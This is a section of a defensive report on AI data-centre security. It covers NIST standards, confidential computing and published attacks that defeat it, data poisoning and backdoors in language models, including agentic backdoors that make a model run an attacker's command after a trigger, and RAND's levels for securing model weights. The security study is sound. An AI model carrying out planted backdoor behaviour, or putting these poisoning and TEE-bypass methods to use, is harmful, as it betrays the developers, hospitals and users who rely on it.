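### The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis

In February 2026, five months before NIST's draft, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of AI training sites. It considered only sites with one owner and one tenant, which excluded most of the risks of sharing. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were designed for but do not fit AI training. The table compares the six gaps it identified with NIST's documents on supercomputers and AI data centres.

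| Gap | The foundation's concern | NIST's response so far |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Most traffic stays inside the cluster, where inspection is difficult | Separate networks |
| Management systems | One break-in can spread across the cluster | Restricted access and a separate network |
| Hardware and firmware | Few suppliers, so buyers have little leverage | Firmware checks and a hardware root of trust |
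| Checkpoints | Standards say too little about access and integrity | A history of access to models and data |
| Detection and response | Ordinary monitoring may not keep up, and stopping a run wastes computing time | Priorities for logging, and monitoring for unusual access |
| Physical security | Standards rarely cover signals leaking from equipment, except at classified sites | Left to other work |

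The overlay's draft supports the complaint about checkpoints. It says, when discussing backups, that intermediate results "have little innate value". That may be true of a weather simulation, but a late checkpoint contains nearly everything a thief would want. The draft also limits SI-7, the integrity control, to system software, firmware and information. It excludes files that users manage, which seem to include a customer's checkpoints.

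The foundation would treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system with strong access and integrity controls. Part of this can be done with little extra work. The training job can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it and check that fingerprint before loading the checkpoint. The fingerprints need to be stored out of reach of anyone who can alter the checkpoints. This avoids scanning the whole storage system, which the overlay's draft calls infeasible.

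The foundation recommends "Tier-0" status, the most protected class of network, for management systems because whoever controls them can control the rest. It also recommends agreed names and response plans for incidents such as stolen weights and poisoned checkpoints. A plan made in advance would help an operator that discovers an intruder in the second week of a training run, when it has to decide quickly whether to accept the cost of halting 1,000 accelerators and which checkpoint it can still trust.

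The foundation's main proposal is an overlay for AI training that starts from the high baseline, whereas NIST's supercomputer overlay starts from the moderate one. The high baseline seems right for the most valuable models, because the foundation expects skilled foreign governments to try to steal them, and a high rating for confidentiality alone makes a system high-impact. Even the high baseline would need additions to protect against such attackers.

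The objection to starting from a higher baseline is cost. The supercomputer overlay already says that some organizations can't afford the second processing site that the moderate baseline requires. A higher baseline would add more requirements that an operator has to replace or justify dropping. The foundation accepts this and asks operators to document where networks of accelerators need substitute controls. The moderate baseline is probably enough for a university cluster that trains small models on public data.

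### What the draft leaves out, and early reactions

Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment. They describe some supply chain and insider threats but leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain operations and personnel to related work. These omissions matter because an attacker who can switch off the cooling can stop a training run without access to the computers. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* lists a virtual workshop on the omitted subjects for July 22 and 23, 2026.

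The draft of SP 800-239 responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Outside groups have also wanted such standards, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that NIST develop one with its AI centre and other agencies. SP 800-239 is a step towards a standard, but Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that established standards are still lacking, and their own recommendations are too general to fill the gap. For example, they tell operators to secure their firmware but not how often to check it.

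*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an early commentary by the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft presents security as a responsibility shared by operators, users and model owners but emphasizes the operators' obligations more. Wiley, which sells help with comments to NIST, urges companies to ask the agency for flexibility. The emphasis on operators is reasonable for firmware and data left in memory, which customers usually can't control. It is less reasonable for checkpoints, because a model's owner can fingerprint its own files and decide which of its staff may read them.

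## Protecting models and data during processing: attestation and confidential computing

The "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and data centre operators is hard to resolve because a measure that protects one party can expose another. Suppose the medicines company runs its model on rented accelerators, and a hospital sends the model patients' questions. If the operator inspects everything that runs on its machines to look for malicious code, it can also read the hospital's questions and copy the company's weights.

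Guo and Tomlinson credit the dilemma to a white paper by NVIDIA, a leading maker of AI accelerators. To hide data in use, they recommend confidential computing, which NVIDIA builds into its chips. Confidential computing benefits the hospital and the company more than the operator.

### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Companies commonly encrypt files on disk and data crossing a network. But accelerators compute with unencrypted numbers, so the serving program has to decrypt the weights before using them, and they stay decrypted while the service runs.

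*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that on an ordinary server, the weights, prompts and answers are readable in main memory and on the links between chips. An administrator who copies the running machine's memory may therefore get the whole model, even if the disk is encrypted and would be useless to a thief.

### From a root of trust to a released key

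NIST's main account of the remedy is *Hardware-Enabled Security* (IR 8320; Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022). It begins with the hardware root of trust, the component that starts the chain of checks when a server boots. The rest of the chain depends on it, so Bartock and colleagues want it to be as small as possible. Building it into unchangeable hardware makes it harder to attack, but also means that nobody can patch a flaw in it.

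In measured boot, the machine keeps a record of what started. Each piece of software computes a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the next piece before handing over control. A small security chip, the trusted platform module, combines each new fingerprint *m*ₖ with the value already in its register:

*R*ₖ = *H*(*R*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *m*ₖ)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every piece and on their order. Malicious firmware that loads third can't erase its own fingerprint, because until the machine restarts, the chip lets software add to the register but not overwrite it.

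In the next step, attestation, the machine signs its measurements with a private key held in the hardware, and a remote party checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. Bartock and colleagues describe a service that does this for whole servers, across thousands of machines. The service helps a cloud operator find servers with outdated firmware, but the operator also writes the approved list, so the service gives little assurance to a customer who doesn't trust the operator.

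Such a customer needs signed evidence about a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that the processor isolates from all other software, including the hypervisor. Confidential computing means processing data inside such an area. The area can hold a single application, but AI services usually use it for a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The evidence can include a public key whose private half exists only inside the protected area, so the customer can encrypt a secret that no other software on the server can open.

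NIST has applied these ideas mostly to containers. IR 8320A, from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, describes a prototype for protecting containers in shared clouds, and IR 8320B, which NIST (2021) first issued as a draft, covers policies for governing them. Bartock and colleagues give product examples from Intel, AMD, Arm, Cisco and IBM, but none from NVIDIA, whose first accelerator with confidential computing shipped the following year, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. A developer can use IR 8320 to understand attestation, but has to look elsewhere to learn how to extend it to an accelerator.

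### Loading weights onto a rented accelerator

The medicines company has 140 gigabytes of weights and wants to run them on one rented accelerator without showing them to the provider. The steps below combine NIST's scheme with the way Intel's and NVIDIA's products work together:

1. The company encrypts the weights with a key, *K*, and uploads the encrypted file. *K* stays on a server in the company's own office.
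2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine with the company's serving program in it. The processor measures the machine's contents at launch.
3. The virtual machine obtains a signed report from the accelerator, checks that it is genuine and in its protected mode, and opens an encrypted channel to it.
4. The virtual machine creates a key pair and asks the company's server for *K*. It sends signed evidence with the launch measurement, the firmware versions, the accelerator's report, its new public key and a random number that the company has just supplied.
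5. The company's server applies its release rule and, if the request passes, encrypts *K* with that public key.
6. The virtual machine recovers *K*, decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the accelerator through the encrypted channel.

The release rule permits a request only if all of these conditions hold:

- the signatures trace back to Intel and NVIDIA
- the launch measurement is on the company's approved list
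- every firmware version is recent enough
- the random number matches, so the evidence is not an old copy

If an administrator at the provider alters the serving program so that it sends the weights to an outside address, the launch measurement changes and the company withholds *K*, leaving the administrator with only an encrypted file. The company's earlier access rule for checkpoints required a job's software to be on an approved list, and attestation lets the company check this without taking the provider's word for it.

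The hospital can check the same evidence before it sends a question. A matching measurement only identifies the program that started, so the hospital also needs to know whether that program keeps copies of the questions. The company could publish the program's code or let an auditor inspect it. It would not have to reveal the weights, because they arrive after launch and are not part of the measurement.

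The operator gains least because it can no longer look inside the virtual machine for malicious code. It can still restrict the machine's network connections, limit its resources or switch it off.

### The cost in speed

Researchers have measured this overhead by running the same model with protection on and off. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, used one NVIDIA H100 and swapped several models in and out of its memory. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented an H100 from Google Cloud and kept one model loaded at a time. Asad and Grunseid tested up to eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 accelerators in one server.

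The table gives throughput loss as a share of ordinary throughput. Some researchers divide by the lower, protected throughput instead, which makes the loss look larger. "B" stands for billions of weights.

| Study | Accelerators | Model and setting | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral, 7B | 15% |
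| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3, 30B | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3, 8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5, 72B, adapted software | About 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B, adapted software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B, adapted software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training, models of 41B and 43B | 10–13% |

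Users also wait longer. When Wang and colleagues sent requests at a fixed rate, the average wait for the first token rose by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. With standard software on the B200 and 64 requests in progress, Asad and Grunseid found that this average rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds.

The accelerator does its arithmetic almost as fast as before, and nearly all the cost comes from communication. Every command from the processor to the accelerator goes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. If the software issues *n* commands for each step of generating text, the added time is roughly

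*n* × 12 microseconds

One common serving program issued about 185 commands per step, for a predicted delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time grew from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, close to the prediction. Bundling many commands into one avoids most of this delay. Handling more requests at once also helps, because they share the delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200, where the penalty shrinks as batches and inputs grow.

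When a model runs on several accelerators, the accelerators also have to encrypt the data they send each other. This takes about 10% to 18% of the bandwidth between them and accounts for all of the training overhead in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Loading a model is slower too. In one test, data reached the accelerator at 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6, so the medicines company's weights would take 40 seconds to load instead of about three. The delay hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for a month, but it helps explain the large losses when models are swapped in and out.

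Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in low overhead figures. They also publish high ones, and the gap between 1% and 39% on the same type of chip suggests that software matters at least as much as hardware. A buyer with standard software should plan for something close to Wang and colleagues' advice to reserve 15% to 25% extra capacity and then test. Their larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection, compared with about 40 without it.

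Asad and Grunseid's figures cover a single server and exclude traffic between servers, which large training runs depend on. Their 10% to 13% for training is therefore not a safe estimate for a run on thousands of accelerators.

### Attacks on protected memory

Since autumn 2025, researchers have published several physical attacks on confidential computing. All of them use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine. The attacker has to open the server to install it.

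The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel acknowledged that such attacks could reach data protected by SGX, its technology for isolating single applications, including the keys that sign attestations. TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines and used them to defeat the protection on NVIDIA accelerators as well. That protection failed because it relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine.

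A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one server because its holder can sign evidence for a machine with no protection, and that evidence would pass the medicines company's release rule. If the company accepts evidence from any genuine Intel chip, guarding the data centre is not enough, because the attacker could extract the key from a server they bought.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer board built with $159 worth of parts. The board makes the memory ignore some updates, so the processor goes on using old data as if it were current. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the board, and can do the rest remotely. On Intel TDX, the researchers read another customer's protected memory and made their own virtual machine pass attestation as somebody else's. The effect on AMD's technology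 was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

These attacks exploit compromises that chip makers made to encrypt large memories quickly. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. DDRop exploits the lack of any check that data is the latest version. Fixing the repeated ciphertext requires a change to the processor's encryption hardware, and the DDRop researchers don't think a simple software patch can fix the missing check.

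Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, said the company planned no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left Intel's position unchanged. Intel had earlier pointed customers to a stronger integrity mode on newer processors for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode would prevent DDRop from tampering with another customer's machine, but would not prevent an attacker from forging the attestation of his own machine. Makers can still choose to fix problems outside their stated limits, as AMD did in December 2025 when it issued updates for a different flaw that required physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

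The makers' reply is consistent with their technical documents, but it fits poorly with the promise to keep data secret from the cloud provider, which owns the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that technicians, people who handle servers in transit, and governments with legal powers might all get the necessary access. *TEE Anchor*, however, notes that tightly guarded data centres are more resistant because an attacker must reach the machine itself. Both points seem right. Confidential computing makes an attack by the provider's staff much harder, since a remote login is no longer enough, but the customer still depends on the provider to guard its servers.

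Intel advises customers to find out who physically controls the machines they trust, and says platform owners can prove during attestation which machines are theirs. The medicines company could therefore add to its release rule a condition that the server must belong to its chosen provider. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then fail the check.

### Attacks that need no visit

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a software-only attack that ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious provider could use its control of the startup firmware to read protected memory on AMD machines and forge attestations. AMD treated this as a vulnerability and released firmware updates. A release rule therefore needs to set a minimum firmware version.

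Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) acknowledges researchers' claim that a malicious host can use a software attack to infer secrets through side channels in the processor, without breaking the encryption. Intel leaves the fix to software developers, who can write programs whose memory use doesn't depend on secret data.

An attacker can also redirect the customer's connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a customer could check the evidence of a genuine server and then send encrypted data to a compromised one. None of the seven ways they tested of tying the evidence to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). For the hospital, a valid attestation would therefore not guarantee where its patients' questions went.

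### Use in production

The Dresden research affected at least one very large service, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, as well as Edgeless Systems' product Contrast. Cloud providers also sell confidential computing. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting it for AI by 2024, according to Unmitigated Risk, and Google announced confidential H100 machines for its container service in May 2025.

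Commercial confidential computing products can be limited. The confidential H100 machine that Wang and colleagues rented, a type Google required, had a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for the medicines company's 140 gigabytes of weights. Such products are much easier to find than figures for how many AI services run on them, and their availability from cloud providers is not evidence that leading developers protect their most valuable weights this way.

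### Attackers and trusted parties

For the medicines company, protection varies by attacker as follows:

| Attacker | Protection from confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk | Good, though ordinary encryption is enough |
| Another tenant, or an intruder who controls the hypervisor | Good if firmware is current and the software resists side channels |
| Provider's administrator working remotely | Good under the same conditions |
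| Anyone who can open the server | Weak |
| Provider that stops the service | None |
| Employee of the company who can approve software or use *K* | None |
| Customer who copies the model through its answers | None |

The provider can always stop the service because it controls the machine's resources. Google, which reviewed Intel TDX, notes that this is why availability is not one of TDX's security goals.

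Guo and Tomlinson write that confidential computing isolates data from unauthorized access, including by data centre operators. That claim is too strong when an operator can install hardware in its own servers, as the TEE.fail attack had shown nine months before they published their draft.

The company still has to trust Intel or AMD and NVIDIA to design their chips well and protect their signing keys. It has to trust its own serving program, because the program handles the decrypted weights and, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains, the confidential virtual machine has full power to configure the accelerator. It also has to trust the employees who maintain the list of approved programs. One of them could approve a program that sends out the weights, and the hardware would correctly attest that an approved program was running.

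## Securing the training pipeline

Attestation can show the hospital that an approved program is serving the medicines company's model, but not that the model itself is sound. Someone may have corrupted the weights months earlier, while the company was collecting data or training. Confidential computing would still protect the corrupted model, but it wouldn't detect the corruption.

### Corrupting a model before it exists

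*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's terms for such attacks and classifies attacks partly by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training and changes what the model learns. Attacks after deployment, such as prompt injection, usually work through the model's inputs without changing its weights.

Anyone who may send the model a question can attempt an attack after deployment. To poison it, an attacker has to influence the training data, the model's parameters or the code that trains it. The medicines company has at least four weak points:

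| Weak point | Example | What the attacker controls, in NIST's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Someone adds papers with false dosage tables | Training data |
| Software packages | An update to an outside library silently drops warnings about drug interactions | Source code |
| Pre-trained models | The company fine-tunes a published model that already has a hidden behaviour | Model |
| Training code | A thief with an engineer's password changes which answers the training program rewards | Source code |

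Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and the company would probably notice the fall in accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes only a few chosen answers. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears in the input, so the model can pass ordinary tests.

Vassilev and colleagues cover malicious packages that interfere with learning, but leave ordinary break-ins, such as a package that steals passwords, to other guides. In one published attack, researchers manipulated the random numbers used in training and made a model less accurate on chosen categories. Defending against someone who controls the training code remains an open problem, partly because training involves so much randomness that it is hard to verify. Fine-tuning a tampered model on clean data does not reliably repair it, because some backdoors persist.

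There are few real cases of training-data poisoning. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of hostile messages from Twitter users, and attackers have also tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter and a malware classifier. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders sent them, which in effect gave the public write access to their training data. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The difficulty depends on how much data the attacker has to change.

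### How many documents are enough

Researchers used to express that amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even 0.1% is a very large amount of text, so a bigger training set seemed to offer some protection.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

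The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The poisoned share of a training set is

*p* = *nL* / *T*

where *n* is the number of poisoned documents, *L* their average length and *T* the total number of tokens. With *n* = 250, *L* = 1,680 and *T* = 260 billion, the share for the largest model was 0.00016%. For the smallest, trained on 12 billion tokens, it was 0.0035%. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text, and this gave it no visible protection. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern: when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success hardly changed.

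A behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish might need more documents. The result also may not hold for the leading models, which are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened that behaviour.

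In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning survives later training. They poisoned only the first stage, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for a model with 600 million parameters. With the other kind of trigger, the largest model did so for only 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

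These figures come from poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, roughly 240 times as much poisoned text as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still sometimes issued the command when only 0.0005% of the tokens were poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents, so the two experiments' results differ less than their headline figures do.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The same kind of training made almost no difference to the poisoned agents described above. Whether the planted behaviour survives seems to depend on when and how the attacker introduces it, so a developer should not rely on later training to remove it.

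### Who can write to the training data

For access control, the number of documents an attacker can add to the training data matters more than the share of the data they make up. Someone with permission to add a few hundred documents to a collection of billions may be able to plant a behaviour in the model. Developers should therefore guard write access to training data about as closely as write access to code.

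The medicines company's fine-tuning policy let its data engineer write to the raw data, so a thief would need only her password to tamper with it. The company could instead let her submit documents to a holding area and have a second person admit them. Limiting how many documents each contributor may add would help less, because an attacker can use several accounts, and one experiment in which an attack with 100 documents failed does not show that 100 is a safe limit.

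Outside data is harder to control. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, covers this problem in detail. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. If an address lapses, whoever buys it decides what later users of the list will download. The agencies estimate that controlling enough addresses to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. To guard against this, the dataset's publisher can attach a cryptographic hash to each item, and users can discard any download that doesn't match.

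Hashes can't verify pages that a developer collects directly from the web, because there is no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many different sites. That is sensible for common knowledge, but it could exclude correct information that few sites publish, such as the dose for a rare disease, which may appear on only two or three. The agencies advise organizations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly.

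For data held inside the organization, the agencies recommend signing the original and having each person who revises it sign the revision. An append-only record of changes makes it hard to alter the data unnoticed. When a training run opens the database, the software should check the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails. This advice is more specific than most of NIST's. The agencies also wrote it for owners of national security systems, which NIST's standards normally do not cover.

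Two of the agencies' suggestions look weak against backdoors. The first, published in May 2025, is to add clean data until it "outnumbers" the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results from that October suggest that adding clean data does little. The second is to suspect an attack if a model's performance changes abruptly, and natural drift in its inputs if the change is slow. But a backdoor may cause no change until someone uses the trigger.

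### NIST's secure development profile

NIST's main guidance on building models safely is SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). Unlike most of its AI security documents, this one is final. It extends the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general guide for software makers, and readers need both. Booth and colleagues add six tasks to the framework and attach AI advice to many of the existing ones. The main additions are:

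- Data provenance: developers analyse data for poisoning and tampering before use, record where it came from, and list the data whose origin they don't know.
- Weights: developers store weights separately from training data and permit only indirect access to them. They should also consider preventing all human access.
- Testing: developers scan models for backdoors as well as ordinary software flaws, and test again after retraining or adding a data source.
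- Releases: developers supply hashes or digital signatures for the model and its components, sign later changes, and document the whole training process.

Booth and colleagues call the profile a starting point and not a checklist, and it does not cover the operation of finished systems. They add that weights are harder to account for than code. A developer can usually rebuild a program from its source and compare the result, but the final weights exist only after training, and nobody can fully track how each piece of data shaped them. Booth and colleagues advise developers to document whatever their secure practices do not cover.

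An auditor needs evidence that a developer carried out these tasks. Booth and colleagues want development tools to produce such evidence automatically, such as signed statements about a dataset's integrity and origin. The checks below are examples for three of the tasks and do not come from NIST.

Task PW.3.1 is to analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering. The auditor would ask for a dated report with the dataset's hash, the tools used, the items flagged and the decision on each. She could also add harmless test documents to a copy of the data and see whether the tools find them. A pass would give only modest reassurance because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, filters work better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the data, and 250 documents can be a tiny part.

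To check PW.3.2, which covers provenance, she could pick 50 documents at random from the training set and trace where each came from, its licence, when it arrived and who changed it. She should also ask what share of the data has no known origin. The task allows unknown origins if the developer records them, so a company could comply even if it didn't know where much of its data came from.

PS.1.3 calls for protecting weights from unauthorized access and modification. The auditor would compare the accounts that can reach the weights with the people and programs that need to, then check the logs for access outside that list. She could recompute a stored file's hash and compare it with the recorded one. She could also ask an ordinary developer to try to overwrite a test checkpoint. The attempt should fail and raise an alert.

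### A checkpoint's path into production

Booth and colleagues do not set out one procedure for approving a model, but their advice can be combined into one. Suppose run 17 at the medicines company has just saved its last checkpoint:

1. The training job computes the file's hash and signs it with a key that belongs to that run. It also records the previous checkpoint, the dataset's hash, the training code and the versions of all software packages.
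2. A model registry, a database of models and their histories, checks the signature and assigns a version number. Nobody can edit the entry afterwards, only add to it.
3. Automated tests look for malicious code, known flaws and wrong doses. The registry stores the results with the hash of the file tested.
4. A pharmacist and a security engineer, neither of whom worked on the run, examine the results. Each signs an approval of that hash.
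5. A release program checks the records and copies the file into the production folder. No person has permission to write there.
6. The serving program checks the hash again before loading the weights. The company keeps the previous release in case it has to go back.

In step 5, the release program copies a file *w* with hash *h* = *H*(*w*) only if all of these conditions hold:

- *h* matches an entry signed by an approved training run
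- every required test passed on a file with hash *h*
- two people approved *h*, and neither of them trained the model or chose its data

If an engineer swaps the file after the tests, its hash changes and the program rejects it. A thief who takes over the pharmacist's account still needs the security engineer's approval. This rule is stricter than the company's earlier policy, which let one evaluator publish a checkpoint alone, and it matches Booth and colleagues' suggestion of multi-party authorization for weights.

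Companies often convert weights to a lower-precision format before serving them, which changes the hash even if nobody has tampered with the file. They should treat the converted weights as a new version, with its own signature and tests. If engineers can convert files after approval without a record, an attacker can alter the weights at the same step.

Human approval also takes time. A company that updates its model every few months has time for two careful reviews per release. One that updates daily would probably have to reserve them for larger changes, such as a new data source, and rely on automated tests for the rest. Booth and colleagues allow for this by suggesting human review only above a risk threshold.

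Guo and Tomlinson write that operators need to document the custody of data from its arrival to its eventual influence on the weights. Documenting custody up to the training run is practical now, but tracing the data's influence on the weights is still largely a research problem. For example, the registry can show that run 17 used a certain dataset, but not which paper the model learned a particular dose from.

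### Harmful data from an authorized person

Suppose the data engineer buys a collection of papers from a reputable supplier, and one of the supplier's contributors has poisoned 300 of them. The supplier signs the collection without knowing this, and the engineer has permission to add it. The training job produces a correctly signed checkpoint. The tests never include the trigger, so both reviewers see good results and approve the release. The model is compromised even though everyone with access followed the rules.

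A signature shows who signed a file and that it has not changed since, but not that its contents are true or safe. An engineer who knowingly chose the poisoned papers would leave almost the same records as one who chose them unknowingly. Requiring a second person to approve new data sources makes deliberate sabotage harder, but that person may be no better than the first at spotting 300 bad papers among millions.

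The company can still limit the damage. If it keeps its training data, as Booth and colleagues suggest, investigators may be able to trace a bad answer back to the documents that caused it. Vassilev and colleagues describe research on this, called "poison forensics". They also recommend treating models as untrusted parts of a larger system. The company could, for example, have ordinary software check every dose in the model's answers against a table that pharmacists maintain.

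Recovery depends on when the poisoned papers entered the pipeline. If the company added them in the last week of training, it can return to a checkpoint from before that week and continue without them. If they were there from the first day, every checkpoint is suspect, and the company may have to train the model again.

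## Protecting model weights from theft

If someone steals a model's weights, the company can't recall the thief's copy. It may not notice the theft, because its own files are still in place. Data poisoning is easier to recover from, because a company that finds poisoned papers in its training data can go back to an earlier checkpoint or train the model again.

### Costly to make, cheap to copy

Nearly everything a developer spends on a model goes into producing one set of files, the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.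 RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens.

A stolen copy also runs outside the developer's control. The developer can close the account of a customer who asks the model for help with a cyberattack, but it can't cut off a thief's access.

Model weights have to be in readable form on every machine that runs the model, and a popular model may run on thousands of machines in several countries. By contrast, a company can use a signing key without taking it out of the sealed device that stores it.

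Model weights are easier to protect because they are large. RAND assumes that leading models take up terabytes and will keep growing, which makes them slow to copy and easier to monitor. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture. Limiting access to the weights also helps, and few people need the files themselves because most staff can work with a model through an interface that doesn't release them.

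RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. RAND's advice doesn't apply to models whose weights the developer has published.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND's report is the source of most terms now used for weight security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From these interviews and published sources, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. The vectors range from tricking an employee to a military takeover. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most experts who commented thought it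 was emerging and likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that were not public.

They also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each Security Level (SL) describes the protection needed against one class:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
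| SL3 | Organized criminals and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance, according to RAND's announcement of the report (RAND, 2024). These figures are rounded averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They are good enough for ranking threats, but a developer couldn't use them to calculate its own chance of losing its weights.

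An attacker needs only one vector that works, so a developer with excellent encryption but careless checks on visitors is only as secure as those checks. The developer should be wary of claiming a security level based on its best safeguards.

In May 2024, RAND recommended that developers first adopt several measures, including independent attempts to break in, programmes to detect insider threats, and confidential computing. It said that none was widely used but all were feasible within a year. RAND offered its security levels as guidelines, not as a compliance regime.

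### SL3: controls against criminals and insiders

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turns RAND's third security level into a list of 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, to counter 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. NIST's baselines, by contrast, give the same starting controls to a payroll system and an AI model if their impact ratings are equal.

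The SL3 list is about as long as NIST's moderate baseline, which has 287 controls and enhancements. Both come from the same catalogue, so an organization that already follows the baseline probably has some of the SL3 controls in place. RAND designed the SL3 controls for developers to phase in over six to 12 months.

Three of the measures RAND recommended in 2024 for protecting model weights seem especially useful against criminals and insiders, and each has a rough counterpart in NIST SP 800-53.

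One way to protect weights is to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems with strict access rules. The nearest NIST control is CM-12, under which an organization records where its important information is and who has access to it. A medicines company, for example, would have to look for copies in its checkpoint folders, serving regions, saved machine images and backups, and perhaps on an engineer's laptop. In a separate list of weight controls, RAND tells developers to use secure servers instead of local devices, but also to back up weights regularly. The company therefore can't keep just one copy, and each backup needs the same protection as the files in use.

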